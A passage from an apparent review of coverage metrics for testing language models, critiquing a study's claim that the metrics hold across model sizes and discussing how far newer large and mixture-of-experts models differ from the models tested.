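| Xie and colleagues | Llama-2, 7 billion | Llama-2, 13 billion |
| Zhou and colleagues | OPT, 125 million | Gemma-2, 27 billion |

Ren and colleagues conclude that the metrics work equally well across model sizes, because they gave the expected order in a similar number of cases for BERT, T5 and Llama-2. But these models also differ in design and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

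The largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, 15 times as many as the largest model in these studies. Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion, or 37 times as many. Leading developers rarely publish the size of their newest models. Current models also often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so a metric that takes the maximum over tokens could reach its limit after a few prompts.

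Many large models, including Kimi K2, also use mixture of experts, a design that none of the tested models has. For each token, such a model selects a few groups of feed-forward units and skips the rest. A skipped unit computes nothing, like a program statement that does not run. A tester could therefore record which groups the tests have used without choosing an activation threshold. This would not show whether the groups gave correct results.
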